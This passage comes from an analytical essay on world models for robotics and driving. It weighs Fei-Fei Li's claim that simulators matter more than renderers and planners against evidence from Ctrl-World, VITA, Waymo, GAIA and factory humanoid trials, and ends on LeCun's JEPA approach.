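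The cube is also easy to simulate, because it is rigid and has a simple shape. A ranking test with cables would be more convincing, since cables are harder to simulate accurately and a policy could do well in simulation by exploiting a cable that bends unrealistically. It would be better still if another laboratory ran the test on its own robots, because World Labs chose the tasks here and has a product to sell.

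## Planners: models that output actions

The policies that World Labs trained and ranked in its simulations are planners, in Li's terms. Given a camera image of a table and the instruction to put a cup on a mark, a planner outputs movements for a robot's arm. In the World Labs text, Li describes planners as the inverse of renderers in many ways.

Roboticists have a more exact pair of terms for this, which Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Cross-Task Generalization in World Action Models?*, set out. A forward dynamics model F predicts the next observation from the present one and an action. An inverse dynamics model D takes two observations and works out an action that could lead from the first to the second:

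o_{t+1} = F(o_t, a_t)

a_t = D(o_t, o_{t+1})

An interactive renderer does roughly the first job, so its true inverse does the second, which requires a picture of the result. Li's remark therefore best fits planners that receive this picture from another model, as some of the newest do.

Li's three kinds of planner differ mainly in what they predict before they act, so the objection that planners aren't world models applies to some more than others.

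### Vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model takes images and an instruction and directly outputs motor commands. Developers usually start with a model that already handles images and text, then train it on recordings of robots at work, often with a person controlling the robot remotely. The model learns to output the command the robot received at each moment.

After training on enough recordings of people pushing cups, such a model will push a new cup about as hard as people usually do, without having to calculate how far the cup will slide. This is quick and works well as long as the cup and table resemble the ones in the recordings, but the model could get the push wrong if the table is wet.

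Some of these models, such as Gemini Robotics 1.5, now reason in words before they move (Google DeepMind, 2025). When a user asks it to sort laundry by colour, Gemini Robotics 1.5 works out that white clothes go in the white bin and the rest in the black one, then chooses a step, such as picking up a red sweater. Reasoning in words helps to break a long job into short ones, but it's probably much less help in predicting how a sweater will hang from a gripper.

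### Model-based planning

A model-based planner predicts what several possible actions would lead to, gives each outcome a score and picks the best.

Suppose a cup stands 12 centimetres from a mark, and the table's edge is 8 centimetres beyond the mark. The robot considers three pushes, which would release the cup at different speeds. A cup released at speed v slides a distance

d = v²/(2μg)

where g is 9.81 m/s² and μ is the coefficient of friction, which the robot estimates at 0.3. Each centimetre between the cup and the mark costs one point, and a fall costs 100.

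| Push | Speed (m/s) | Predicted slide | Predicted outcome | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 0.6 | 6.1 cm | Stops 5.9 cm short | 5.9 |
| Medium | 0.8 | 10.9 cm | Stops 1.1 cm short | 1.1 |
| Hard | 1.2 | 24.5 cm | Falls off the table | 100 |

The robot chooses the medium push. If the friction is really 0.4, the cup slides only 8.2 centimetres, so the robot looks again and plans a second push from there. Roboticists call this cycle of predicting, acting and looking again model-predictive control. It corrects small errors well, but it can't undo a push that knocks the cup onto the floor.

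The best choice can therefore change if the robot is unsure about the friction. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the table is wet and μ is only 0.15. The medium push would then send the cup 21.7 centimetres, over the edge, while the gentle one would send it 12.2, almost exactly to the mark. The expected costs are:

- Gentle: 0.8 × 5.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 4.8
- Medium: 0.8 × 1.1 + 0.2 × 100 = 20.9

The gentle push is now better, although it will probably leave the cup short. A planner that used only the most likely friction value would have taken a one-in-five risk of breaking the cup.

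Longer plans are harder to get right. Three choices at each of ten steps give 59,049 possible sequences, so a planner normally tries only some of them. Prediction errors also build up from step to step, which is why PAN 2 got three-quarters of single steps right but only a third of whole plans.

The predictions can come from a formula, a physics engine or a learned model. *Render the Robot, Generate the World* (2026) notes that video models that respond to actions have already helped with model-predictive control. The candidate actions can come from another policy. For example, a vision-language-action model could suggest several pushes, and a video model could show where each would leave the cup.

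The same paper points out a waste of effort in most video models for robots. They receive the robot's actions as numbers and have to learn how those numbers move the arm in the picture, even though the arm's mechanics and the camera's position largely determine this. Engineers can calculate that part and leave the model to predict what happens to the cup. (Yann LeCun also wants agents to plan by comparing predicted outcomes, but in a compressed form instead of pictures.)

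### World action models

Robotics researchers traditionally trained the world model and the policy separately. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) explains that the policy was a small network that used the world model's internal representation, so learning to predict the world never changed the policy's parameters. Ha and Schmidhuber built their racing agent this way, with an 867-parameter controller.

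A world action model learns to predict the future and the action together. If o is the present observation, ℓ the instruction, o′ a future observation and a the action, it learns the probability p(o′, a | o, ℓ). By the ordinary rules of probability, this splits into two parts:

p(o′, a | o, ℓ) = p(o′ | o, ℓ) · p(a | o, o′, ℓ)

The first part predicts what the robot would see if it carried out the instruction. The second is an inverse dynamics model, which finds the action to get there. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026), a tutorial, describes four ways of combining the two jobs:

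- A video model generates pictures of the task, and a separate inverse dynamics model converts them into actions.
- The part that chooses actions uses the video model's internal features.
- One model generates the video and the actions jointly.
- The model predicts video as an extra exercise while it learns to choose actions.

None of these necessarily compares different actions. For the cup, a world action model would typically generate a video of the cup sliding to the mark and a matching push. It wouldn't predict that the hard push sends the cup over the edge unless engineers added a step to check. In this respect it is closer to a vision-language-action model than to the model-based planner above, even though it predicts the future.

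The main attraction is the amount of training data. Ordinary videos don't record motor commands, but they show how things move. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* describes designs that separate video from actions enough that one network can learn from both robot recordings and videos without action labels, including videos of human hands. The model still needs some recordings with motor commands to learn to act, and the tutorial notes that these are much scarcer than ordinary videos.

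The main drawback is speed, because generating good video takes a lot of computation. *ZimaBlue* (2026) warns that generating it while the robot moves can reduce how often the robot corrects its course. Many joint models also predict video and actions over the same short period, even though a robot may need to look several seconds ahead to plan a task and adjust its grip many times a second.

Some developers avoid the delay by using video prediction only in training. The survey *Physical AI* cites GR-2, which learned from 38 million video clips but only needs to output actions when it runs. Seer, by contrast, has to predict future images as it works. Results from Fast-WAM suggest that robots can often act without predicting images, though according to the survey, real-world evidence is still limited.

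### Whether world action models can handle new tasks

A model trained on millions of videos might handle tasks that no robot has demonstrated to it, and there is some evidence for this. *ZimaBlue* cites DreamZero, which adapts a video model to predict video and actions together, as showing that physical knowledge from video can improve performance on unseen tasks and new robots.

Zhao and colleagues tested the idea more directly by separating the prediction from the action. They trained an inverse dynamics model, AoE, on 9,637 hours of robot data and then kept it fixed. They had video models generate clips of a robot doing tasks left out of training, used AoE to work out the movements between frames, and carried out those movements in a simulator. For comparison, they did the same with real recordings of the tasks, and they also replayed the recorded actions directly.

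These are the average success rates on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The last two rows include the team's new training method, VITA:

| Source of the robot's movements | Success |
|---|---|
| Recorded actions, replayed directly | 72.3% |
| Recorded video, converted by AoE | 57.0% |
| Video from Wan 2.2, converted by AoE | 0.3% |
| Video from Cosmos, converted by AoE | 0.4% |
| Video from Wan 2.2 with VITA | 47.0% |
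| Video from Cosmos with VITA | 51.7% |

AoE did reasonably well with recorded video, so the generated videos were the main reason for the near-zero scores. Even with 50 attempts at each task, the success rates reached only 5.9% for Cosmos and 4.6% for Wan. The models reproduced irrelevant background in detail but drew the gripper flat, with its fingers in impossible positions, or added things that contradicted the scene. Even a finger error that a viewer might overlook will make a robot miss the cup if it copies the movement.

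VITA trains the video model to avoid errors that would change the robot's actions. The team runs each predicted frame through AoE and compares the resulting action with the one AoE gets from the real frame and the one the robot actually took. They then penalise the video model for any differences. The penalty is small for a wrong shade of wallpaper, which hardly affects the action, but large for a misplaced gripper. On the harder version of RoboTwin, a set of tasks for two-armed robots, VITA raised Wan's success rate from 1.3% to 40.4%.

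A model trained this way might learn to make frames that suit AoE in particular. But the movements still had to complete the task in the simulator, so the gain there is real. The tasks were new, but the kind of simulation was familiar, since the video models had trained on other tasks from the same benchmarks. AoE also fails when the gripper stays out of the camera's view for long.

Zhao and colleagues tested two complete world action models separately from the experiment that produced the rise to 47%. These tests used the models' own actions and changed the surroundings instead of the tasks. One of the models, LingBot-VA, succeeded in 98.5% of attempts under the conditions it had trained in, but only 35.1% when conditions such as the lighting, background, layout and camera changed. VITA raised that to 47.2%. Without VITA, changing the camera alone reduced the model's success rate to 9.5%.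 A robot that does a task almost perfectly in one room may fail most of the time in another, which is very close to Li's complaint about demonstrations.

### Li's verdict on robot demonstrations

Li wrote in June 2026 that almost all robot demonstrations from the previous two years took place in heavily constrained laboratories, with few kinds of objects and short tasks. She added that none had been tested at the "complexity, variability, or duration that real-world deployment demands".

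Robot developers' own descriptions support the first half of this. Eight weeks later, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced new Google DeepMind models and described most robots as "pre-programmed or teleoperated for narrow, repetitive task sequences". The company's results were uneven too. According to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, an Apollo humanoid picked things up from a shelf in 76.3% of attempts but from the floor in only 45.7%. It succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb and 36% of attempts to screw one in.

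The second half was probably too sweeping, at least about duration. In November 2025 the robot maker Figure reported that its humanoids had run for more than 1,250 hours at a BMW plant in South Carolina, where they loaded over 90,000 sheet-metal parts. That is far longer than a demonstration or the five one-hour runs World Labs reported in July. But the robots did one repetitive job, so the deployment provides little evidence about variability.

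The best-known result since the essay is from Google DeepMind's test of Gemini Robotics 2.5, a vision-language-action model, at Mercedes-Benz. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced the result on 10 November. According to *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026), an Apollo 2 humanoid picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into matching containers in the order the production line needed. The robot worked on lines in use at Kecskemét in Hungary and Sindelfingen in Germany, and succeeded 96% of the time. A second model, Gemini Robotics ER, tracked the overall job while 2.5 moved the arms and hands.

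This took place outside the laboratory, which addresses part of Li's criticism. The order of the brackets varied with the cars on the line, and bulk bins are less tidy than a laboratory table. Still, the only job was sorting one broad type of part, which is much less varied than an hour in a kitchen.

凤凰网科技 reports that Google DeepMind didn't disclose the length of the robot's trial, the number of attempts or the pace of the line. The number of attempts affects how precisely the success rate can be estimated. If the robot succeeded in 48 of 50 attempts, or 96%, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 99%. With the same percentage over 1,000 attempts, the range would be roughly 95% to 97%.

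It also matters whether the 96% success rate is for single brackets or whole containers. If a container holds ten brackets, a 96% rate per bracket would mean the robot fills only about two-thirds of containers without a mistake. A 96% rate per container would be much more impressive, because the robot would have to place about 99.6% of brackets correctly.

According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), Apptronik, which makes the robot, told reporters that a few weeks of extra training improved performance markedly and that performance dropped little in the move to the live line. That is encouraging for factories, where a few weeks of preparation is reasonable for a job that lasts years. A home robot would have to handle new objects and requests every day without that preparation.

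Google DeepMind's laboratory tests covered far more variety, with over 200 tasks. 智东西 gives some of the success rates, with those of an earlier baseline model for comparison:

| Task | Baseline | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Closing a toolbox lid | 0% | 93% |
| Taking down a hanging cup and putting it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Untying a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
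| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
| Folding trousers | 0% | 40% |

Progress is fast, and the sets of objects are no longer narrow. But the model still failed about half of its attempts with the dustpan and more than half with the trousers. General-purpose language models, which can also control robots, are likewise improving quickly at household chores but still fail often. So the evidence since June has weakened Li's point about laboratories more than her point about reliability. No published result yet combines the variety of the laboratory tests with the success rate at Mercedes-Benz over a long period.

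Speed is another obstacle to using humanoids in factories. Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* reported in August 2026 that the robots were still slower than people.

Warehouses, one of the three settings Li named, may provide a better test of her verdict. The logistics company GXO plans to use up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo robots over four years, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). The plan depends on successful trials. If the companies publish how many items the robots move in ordinary shifts and how often a person has to step in, those figures will be better evidence than a success rate reported without the number of attempts.

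## Is simulation the most important of the three?

Li thinks reliable robots will depend on simulators, which is one reason she ranks simulators above renderers and planners. She makes her case in a few paragraphs of the World Labs essay without numbering the steps. In order, they are roughly:

1. Renderers aim at visual plausibility instead of physical accuracy, so nobody should trust them to design a building or train a robot.
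2. Planners are immature, and no robot demonstration has yet met the demands of real work.
3. Language is an abstraction of the world and pixels are a projection of it, but geometry, physics and dynamics "are the world itself".
4. A model that has mastered geometry, physics and dynamics can therefore produce both the look of a scene and the consequences of an action.
5. A model that masters only rendering, or only planning, "cannot do either".
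6. So simulation is the bridge between the other two, and the most consequential of the three.

Li gave a shorter version on Bloomberg a few days later. In the clip a16z (2026) posted on X on 8 June, she calls the simulator "the linchpin of the three" and says it "could become a renderer" and "could become a planner".

Li ranks simulators first because a good simulator would supply what renderers and planners need, while neither of them could replace it. The faults of renderers and planners don't justify this ranking, since Li also says that simulation has the hardest open problems.

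### Getting pictures from a state

The phrase "the world itself" is an overstatement, because a simulator contains only a description of the world, which can be inexact. MuJoCo, for example, lets a cup sink slightly into the table it stands on. Li's sounder point is that a program can use a complete state to calculate what any camera would see, but has to guess part of the state if it has only a picture. A photograph of a closed door, for instance, doesn't show whether the door is locked, which a complete state would include.

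Programmers have known how to do the first calculation for decades. For each pixel, the program follows the line of sight to the nearest surface and works out how much light that point sends back. If a small lamp lights a matt surface, the brightness L follows a simple rule:

L ∝ ρ · cos θ / r²

ρ is the share of light that the surface reflects, r is the distance to the lamp, and θ is the angle between the incoming light and a line straight out from the surface. Suppose a lamp hangs one metre above a table. At a point on the table two metres from the lamp, θ is 60 degrees, so the table is an eighth as bright there as directly under the lamp. Film studios use much more elaborate versions that also follow light as it bounces between surfaces.

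The program does need the colour and finish of every surface and the position of every lamp, which a collision mesh leaves out. Li's definition of state includes every property, so it covers these, but somebody has to supply them. This part of her argument is right in principle, though making a convincing kitchen can take a lot of work.

### Getting actions from a state

Choosing an action is harder. A program that enforces the rules of chess is a perfect simulator of chess. It has the complete state of the board and can calculate the result of any legal move, but it can't choose which move to play. There are 197,281 ways to play the first two moves on each side, and the rules don't specify which are good. A chess engine also needs a search through possible moves and a way to judge the resulting positions.

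A robot that knows the state s faces the same problem. In symbols, a model-based planner chooses

a* = argmax over a of Σ T(s′|s, a) · V(s′)

The sum runs over possible next states s′. A simulator supplies the transition rule T, but engineers still have to supply a method of searching through the actions and V, which measures how good a state is for the robot's goal. They can instead train a policy by letting it practise in the simulator, as World Labs did for its cable-handling robots, but the simulator is still only part of what they need.

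Li's essay is careful to say that "action consequences (for planners)" can be derived from a simulator, which is true. On Bloomberg, she said that a simulator "could become a planner", but she left out the search or training this would require.

Planners can also work without a simulator, since a vision-language-action model can learn from recordings alone. Li could reply that such models will remain unreliable until they train in simulation, but that is a forecast about robotics and doesn't follow from the nature of geometry and physics.

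### Whether a renderer can do more than render

The claim that a model which masters only rendering "cannot do either" is the weakest step in the argument, and the essay contains two objections to it. Li writes earlier that a model able to render a cup from any angle "ought, in principle" to be able to simulate a push and plan a grasp. She later reports that robotics labs have used a pretrained video renderer as the backbone of models that predict the world and the robot's actions together.

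The word "only" may reconcile these passages, since a video model trained on robot data no longer masters only rendering. But then the claim doesn't favour simulators, because a simulator also needs extra parts to draw a realistic picture or choose an action. Li is comparing an ideal simulator, one that has mastered its subject, with today's renderers. An ideal renderer, which could correctly draw the result of any push, would also be very useful to a robot.

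So whether renderers are a dead end for robotics depends on how well the adapted versions work. Video companies are trying to make such versions work. Runway's *Introducing GWM-1* (2025) describes a family of world models built on the company's video generator, Gen-4.5. One of them takes robot commands and generates what would happen next. At launch, it was trained separately from the models for explorable scenes and talking characters, though Runway hoped to merge them.

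### Generated video for self-driving cars

Developers of self-driving cars have gone furthest with this, because they need to test situations that are too rare or dangerous to stage. In February, Waymo (2026) introduced the Waymo World Model, which it built on Genie 3, one of Li's examples of a renderer.

Waymo gave Genie 3 further training so that it would produce what a Waymo car's sensors would record. This includes camera images and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Engineers can control a scene in three ways:

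- Driving inputs change the car's route, for example to find out whether it could safely have gone ahead at a point where it gave way.
- A scene layout sets the roads, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users.
- A written description changes the weather or time of day, or creates a whole scene.

Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, and an elephant. The company can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what one of its cars would have sensed there.

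Waymo argues that video training helps because most driving simulators learn only from a company's own road recordings, and its fleet has never driven through a tornado. It also compares its model with reconstructions made of Gaussian splats. These break down visually when the simulated car strays too far from the recorded route, because no camera captured the missing views. A video model can fill them in. (The criticism applies less to Marble, which also generates parts of a scene that nobody photographed.)

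*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) makes the same criticism of reconstructions. NVIDIA adapted its Cosmos video model with 21,000 hours of driving scenarios, and the resulting model responds to a driving policy in real time.

The British company Wayve has developed its own series of models, called GAIA. *GAIA-2* (2025) describes an early version, which compresses the view from each of the car's cameras separately, combines the compressed views, and generates the next ones by removing noise, guided by the recent past and each camera's position. James (2025), in *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation*, reported that Wayve offered the successor, GAIA-3, in December 2025 for checking the safety of driving systems. According to EVmagz, GAIA-3 cut the rejection rate for synthetic tests about fivefold, and early internal tests suggested a closer match between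 simulated and real driving.

GAIA-4 followed in August 2026. TMTPost reported in October that it can place the driving system in a closed loop, so the system's decisions change what it sees next. In an open-loop test, engineers play the system a recording and compare its choices with what the human driver did. If the system brakes, the recording continues unchanged, whereas in a closed loop the car in front gets further away and the system has to deal with the results of its own braking.

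These projects show that serious developers find generated video useful for testing. They provide much less evidence that it makes cars drive better. Waymo says the model helps prepare its driving system for rare events, but its announcement gives no measured effect on driving. It would also be hard to check whether the generated elephant behaves like a real one, which matters because whether a car should wait or reverse depends on what the elephant is likely to do.

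Driving may also suit video models unusually well because it mostly involves avoiding contact, whereas a robot hand has to touch things to do almost anything. A video model that gets collisions slightly wrong could still train a car to keep its distance.

### Ctrl-World and the rise from 38.7% to 83.4%

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) took on a harder test in *Ctrl-World*, turning a video generator into a simulator where a robot arm can practise. They started with Stable Video Diffusion, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that turns a picture into a short clip, and made three changes. The new model generates the views of three cameras together, including one on the robot's wrist. It receives the arm's planned position for each frame it generates. It also receives seven earlier frames, each labelled with the arm's position at the time, so that it has a record of what a place looked like when the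 arm was last there.

The wrist camera is there to prevent the model from showing an object snapping into the gripper before anything touches it. This can happen when the model has a view of the table from only one side, which doesn't always show whether the fingers have reached the object.

Guo and colleagues trained the model on DROID, a public collection of 95,599 recordings of a robot arm in 564 scenes. About 19,000 of the recordings show failures, which are important because a model trained only on successful grasps might show every grasp succeeding.

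To use Ctrl-World, they connect it to a robot policy in a loop:

1. The policy receives the camera images and an instruction, and outputs the arm's next movements, up to about a second's worth.
2. Ctrl-World generates what the cameras would show during those movements.
3. The policy receives the last of the generated images and outputs its next movements.

The loop can run for more than 20 seconds. It does not record the objects' mass or coordinates, so Ctrl-World is a renderer by Li's definition, even though its pictures are for a robot.

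The team first checked whether the model could predict which policies work best. They ran three vision-language-action models from the company Physical Intelligence on seven kinds of task, such as folding a towel, wiping a table and closing a laptop, on a real robot and in Ctrl-World. Averaged over the seven, the success rates were:

| Policy | Real robot | Ctrl-World |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 34% | 19% |
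| π0-FAST | 48% | 29% |
| π0.5 | 76% | 49% |

Ctrl-World ranks the policies correctly but underestimates all of them, especially when the robot has to move a hinged or sliding part. π0.5 closed the laptop in 70% of real attempts and 5% of generated ones. It put an object in the drawer in 80% of real attempts and 30% of generated ones. On the laptop task, π0 and π0-FAST both scored zero in Ctrl-World, though one succeeded in 15% of real attempts and the other in 50%. The generated results for that task therefore gave no reason to prefer the better of the two.

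Guo and colleagues then used the model for training. They had π0.5 attempt unfamiliar tasks in Ctrl-World 400 times each. Left alone, the policy tended to do the same thing every time, so they varied its starting position or reworded the instruction. For example, "place glove in box" became "pick up the cloth and put it inside the box". People watched the generated videos and kept 25 to 50 successful ones per task, and the team trained the policy further on those. Success rose in all four groups of tasks:

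| What the task tests | Example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Pick up the object at the top right | 29% | 88% |
| Size | Pick up the larger red block | 44% | 91% |
| Direction | Fold the towel from left to right | 58% | 80% |
| New objects | Pick up a glove or a stapler | 25% | 75% |

The averages of the four groups, before rounding, are the 38.7% and 83.4% that made the study well known.

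This is direct evidence against Li's statement that renderers cannot be trusted to train a robot, but it covers only one kind of learning. Most of these tasks were hard because the policy failed to match the instruction to the right object or direction. It could already pick up a glove to some extent, and the training taught it to do so when somebody said "glove". Guo and colleagues don't expect their model to be accurate enough to improve the robot's physical skill at instructions it has already learned, and the laptop results suggest they are right.

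The study also weakens Li's reason for distrusting renderers. A caption such as "a robot closes a laptop" fits countless videos, so a model trained on captions can produce any plausible one. If the model also receives the arm's exact movements, far fewer outcomes fit, and it is penalized for showing a different one. It is still trained to match video, but a plausible video is now more likely to be accurate. It can still be wrong, because a barely visible error at the hinge may decide whether the laptop closes.

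Longer tasks would be harder. TMTPost quotes the computer scientist Zhou Zhihua as saying that a world model's errors grow with the square of the number of steps. If so, a 20-second prediction would have 16 times the error of a five-second one. Guo and colleagues used a small video generator from 2023 and expected better ones to reduce the problem. Video models may have improved since then. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) introduced the successor to Genie 3 in October 2026 and listed "advanced physics" among its features.

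### The reply from World Labs in July

Li didn't address Ctrl-World in her essay, but she and her colleagues touched on the subject in a July 2026 discussion. The interviewer, Martin Casado, said that many robotics companies now planned to use a video model, and asked how World Labs' approach differed. Yunzhu Li, SceniX's co-founder, answered that a robot needs a world that stays consistent over space, time, viewpoints and kinds of interaction. In many existing video models, he said, when a robot pushes an object, the object "just magically disappears". The robot then can't learn whether the push was a good idea.

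Tests of video models' memory support him, since most models have trouble with objects that leave the view and return. But this fault doesn't spoil every clip. A policy can learn from 50 good clips even if the model also produced many bad ones, provided someone removes the bad ones, as Guo and colleagues did.

Yunzhu Li also said that a simulation doesn't have to be perfect. Legged robots can walk on snow and through bushes that nobody simulated precisely. Their developers simulated the essential structure of the problem and varied the rest. This is a fair defence of physics engines, but it also supports video models, because if a rough simulation is good enough, a rough video might be too.

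His better arguments for an explicit state concerned control. An engineer can set the friction in a physics engine to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and know exactly which conditions the robot has practised in. A video model has no such setting. An engineer can also train a robot in simulation to work faster than a person. A robot can't learn this from recordings of remote-controlled robots, because people operate them slowly.

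A physics engine also allows tests to be scored automatically, an advantage that neither speaker mentioned. A program can read the angle of a simulated laptop's lid and decide whether the laptop is closed, millions of times if necessary. In Ctrl-World, people had to watch the videos to judge the results. Guo and colleagues suggest that another AI model could do the judging, but that model would make mistakes of its own.

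Fei-Fei Li argued more broadly that simulation lets people and robots work through events that haven't happened, which no amount of real data can fully replace. Her example was Waymo, which she said relies more on simulation than on real-world data. Waymo does report billions of simulated miles, many of them presumably from older simulators. But the system it presented in February as its new standard is built on a model she calls a renderer, which makes Waymo an awkward example for her ranking.

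The two speakers used "simulation" more broadly than the essay does. Yunzhu Li defined it as predicting how the environment changes when a robot acts, and said the model could be physics-based, learned or "somewhere in the middle". He expects World Labs to start with more physics and move towards learning as data accumulates. By that definition, Ctrl-World and the Waymo World Model are simulators. TMTPost's October article uses a similar definition and reverses Fei-Fei Li's labels, counting Waymo's and Wayve's models as typical simulators and Marble as a renderer.

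The broader definition makes the linchpin claim much easier to defend, because hardly anyone doubts that robots benefit from predicting the results of their actions. But the claim then no longer supports the essay's advice to invest in explicit geometry and physics, since a video model could make those predictions without either.

### Physics from an engine, appearance from a model

Engineers can use a conventional engine and a generative model together. TMTPost describes companies doing this with NVIDIA's Cosmos Transfer, using the engine to keep the physics and geometry accurate and the generative model to make the pictures realistic and varied.

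Suppose a robot has to learn to push a cup to a mark. The engine calculates that the cup slides 11 centimetres, draws the scene in plain grey, and records the distance from the camera to every point. The generative model turns this into one video of a china cup on an oak table in morning light and another of a plastic cup on a steel counter at night. The cup slides 11 centimetres in both, and the engineer needs to build only one kitchen to show the robot many different ones.

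This design fits Li's argument in one respect, because the engine determines what happens and the video model only adds visual detail. It also shows why rendering is more than a by-product of simulation. An engine could draw the oak table itself, but only after somebody had described the grain, the varnish and the light. A model that has learned from millions of videos can draw the table with much less work.

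The hybrid has the weaknesses of both parts. If the engine's friction is wrong, the robot will learn to push too hard in all those kitchens. If the generative model draws the cup a centimetre left of its true position, the robot will learn to reach for the wrong place. Someone also still has to build an elephant in the engine before a simulated car can encounter one. Waymo's layout control is a looser compromise, in which engineers specify where the road users are and the video model generates the rest.

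On present evidence, an explicit simulator is most useful where a robot has to touch things and small errors matter, while generated video is most useful for unfamiliar scenes, objects and instructions. The simulator's advantage in contact tasks is a good reason to work on simulators, but a weak reason to rank them first in general.

### A comparison that would settle it

Nobody in this debate has yet published an experiment that tests Li's ranking for robots by comparing video models with simulation. Guo and colleagues compared Ctrl-World with two other video models, and World Labs compared its simulation with reality.

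A fair test would train one copy of a policy in a physics engine, a second in a video model that responds to actions, a third in a hybrid of the two, and a fourth on extra recordings of real robots. Each approach would get the same budget, including the wages of the people who build the scenes or judge the videos, because a simulator that gives better results after months of modelling might still be worse value for money. All four copies would then attempt the same tasks on real robots, in rooms where none of them had trained.

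The tasks should separate understanding from physical skill. "Pick up the larger block" tests understanding, while closing a laptop or plugging in a cable tests physical skill. The researchers would also need about 290 attempts with each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 80% and 70% at the usual significance threshold.

Driving needs a slightly different test. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* argues for closed-loop tests and for reporting rare events separately, since average city driving is a weak test. If one test drive in a thousand contained an emergency, a car that failed every emergency could still score 99.9%. The survey adds that a model shouldn't lose marks just because its prediction differs from the recorded outcome, since there may be several safe outcomes. Researchers could hold back recordings of real near-misses, have each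 simulator recreate them from their opening seconds, and check whether it assigns roughly the right probabilities to the likely outcomes.

Li's ranking would be much better supported if the robots trained in the physics engine were clearly better at handling laptops, drawers and cables for the same cost. If the robots trained on video did just as well, explicit simulators would still be useful to architects, who need measurements, but they would no longer be central to robotics.

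## Yann LeCun's different idea of a world model

Yann LeCun thinks robots can predict what their actions will do without generated video or explicit simulators. He is a professor at New York University and won the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), he left Meta in late 2025 after about 12 years as its chief AI scientist. He then founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs in Paris, where he is executive chairman. The company has raised over $1 billion.

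Yann LeCun said in May 2026, on the podcast episode *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (Unsupervised Learning, 2026), that a world model enables an AI agent "to predict the consequences of its own actions". The Associated Press article *‘Godmother of AI’ and tech entrepreneurs draw investors by pivoting from chatbots* (2026) quotes this definition and his complaint that the term "is quickly becoming a buzzword". His definition requires an agent that acts, but the model doesn't have to produce anything a person could look at.

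Brown University (2026) reports a lecture in which LeCun said that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcome of their actions, which might make them dangerous. LeCun's (2026) slides for the lecture describe two ways to build an agent. The first goes straight from a situation to an action, as a vision-language-action model does. The second uses a world model to predict the results of various actions and searches for one that accomplishes the task. AMI Labs builds the second kind. The first kind can still work well in a narrow job, such as sorting brackets at Mercedes-Benz.

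### Why LeCun rejects pixel prediction

LeCun agrees with Li that text is not enough, and he supports this with a calculation in *World Models*, a talk he gave at ETH Zurich in June 2026. A typical language model trains on about 20 trillion words, or roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take a person some 400,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the child's two million optic nerve fibres each carry about one byte per second:

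16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

So a child sees about as much data in four years as a language model is trained on. Most of what the child sees is repetitive, because a kitchen wall looks much the same from one second to the next. LeCun replies that a system needs repetition to learn, since it can't predict one part of its data from another if the parts have nothing in common. Still, the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much there is to learn. The calculation is also an argument only against training on text alone, which the leading companies no longer do.

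LeCun disagrees with many other world-model researchers about what a model should learn from video. In Zurich he asked the audience to imagine a camera that turns across the lecture hall and stops halfway. A model could predict that the room continues, and perhaps that it has windows, but it couldn't predict what each person in the remaining seats looks like. If engineers train it to predict every pixel, it may produce a blurry average of the possible faces. LeCun said he had tried to train models of this kind for about 15 years and had mostly failed for the first ten.

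Modern video generators avoid the blur, but LeCun thinks they do so by solving an easier problem, since they need to produce only one convincing audience and don't have to represent all the other possible ones. He acknowledges that they usually predict in a compressed form and then turn the result into pixels, but that form still has to contain enough detail to draw the faces. AMI Labs' mission statement, *Real World. Real Intelligence* (2026), describes models that ignore such details if they are unpredictable.

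### How latent prediction works

LeCun's design is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It has two main parts. An encoder, E, turns each observation into a list of numbers, the representation. A predictor, P, takes the present representation and an action and estimates the next representation. In symbols:

z_t = E(o_t)

ẑ_{t+1} = P(z_t, a_t)

loss = ‖ẑ_{t+1} − E(o_{t+1})‖

Here o_t is the current camera image, a_t is the action, and the hat marks a prediction. The bars stand for the distance between two representations, often the sum of the absolute differences between their numbers. The loss never compares pixels, and the model needs no decoder to produce an image.

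When a robot pushes a cup past a houseplant whose leaves are trembling in a draught, a model that predicts pixels is penalized for every leaf it misplaces. A JEPA can reduce its loss by leaving the leaves' exact positions out of its representation while keeping the cup's position, which it can predict from the push.

"Abstract" describes such a representation better than "compressed", the word people often use. The encoder can leave out details that a viewer would notice, but its output isn't necessarily smaller than the picture. In *V-JEPA 2*, the main example so far, the encoder turns an image of 256 by 256 pixels into a grid of 16 by 16 positions with 1,408 numbers at each. The image has 196,608 colour values, and the grid has 360,448 numbers.

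### How researchers prevent collapse

If the encoder outputs the same numbers for every image, the predictor can always be right by repeating them. The formula would then give a loss of zero, even though the model had learned nothing about cups. This failure is known as collapse, which *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026), a paper on self-driving cars, defines as all representations converging to a constant vector.

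One way to prevent collapse uses two copies of the encoder. The first copy learns from the loss in the usual way. The second produces the target for each prediction, and its parameters are a slowly updated average of the first copy's:

θ_target ← m·θ_target + (1 − m)·θ

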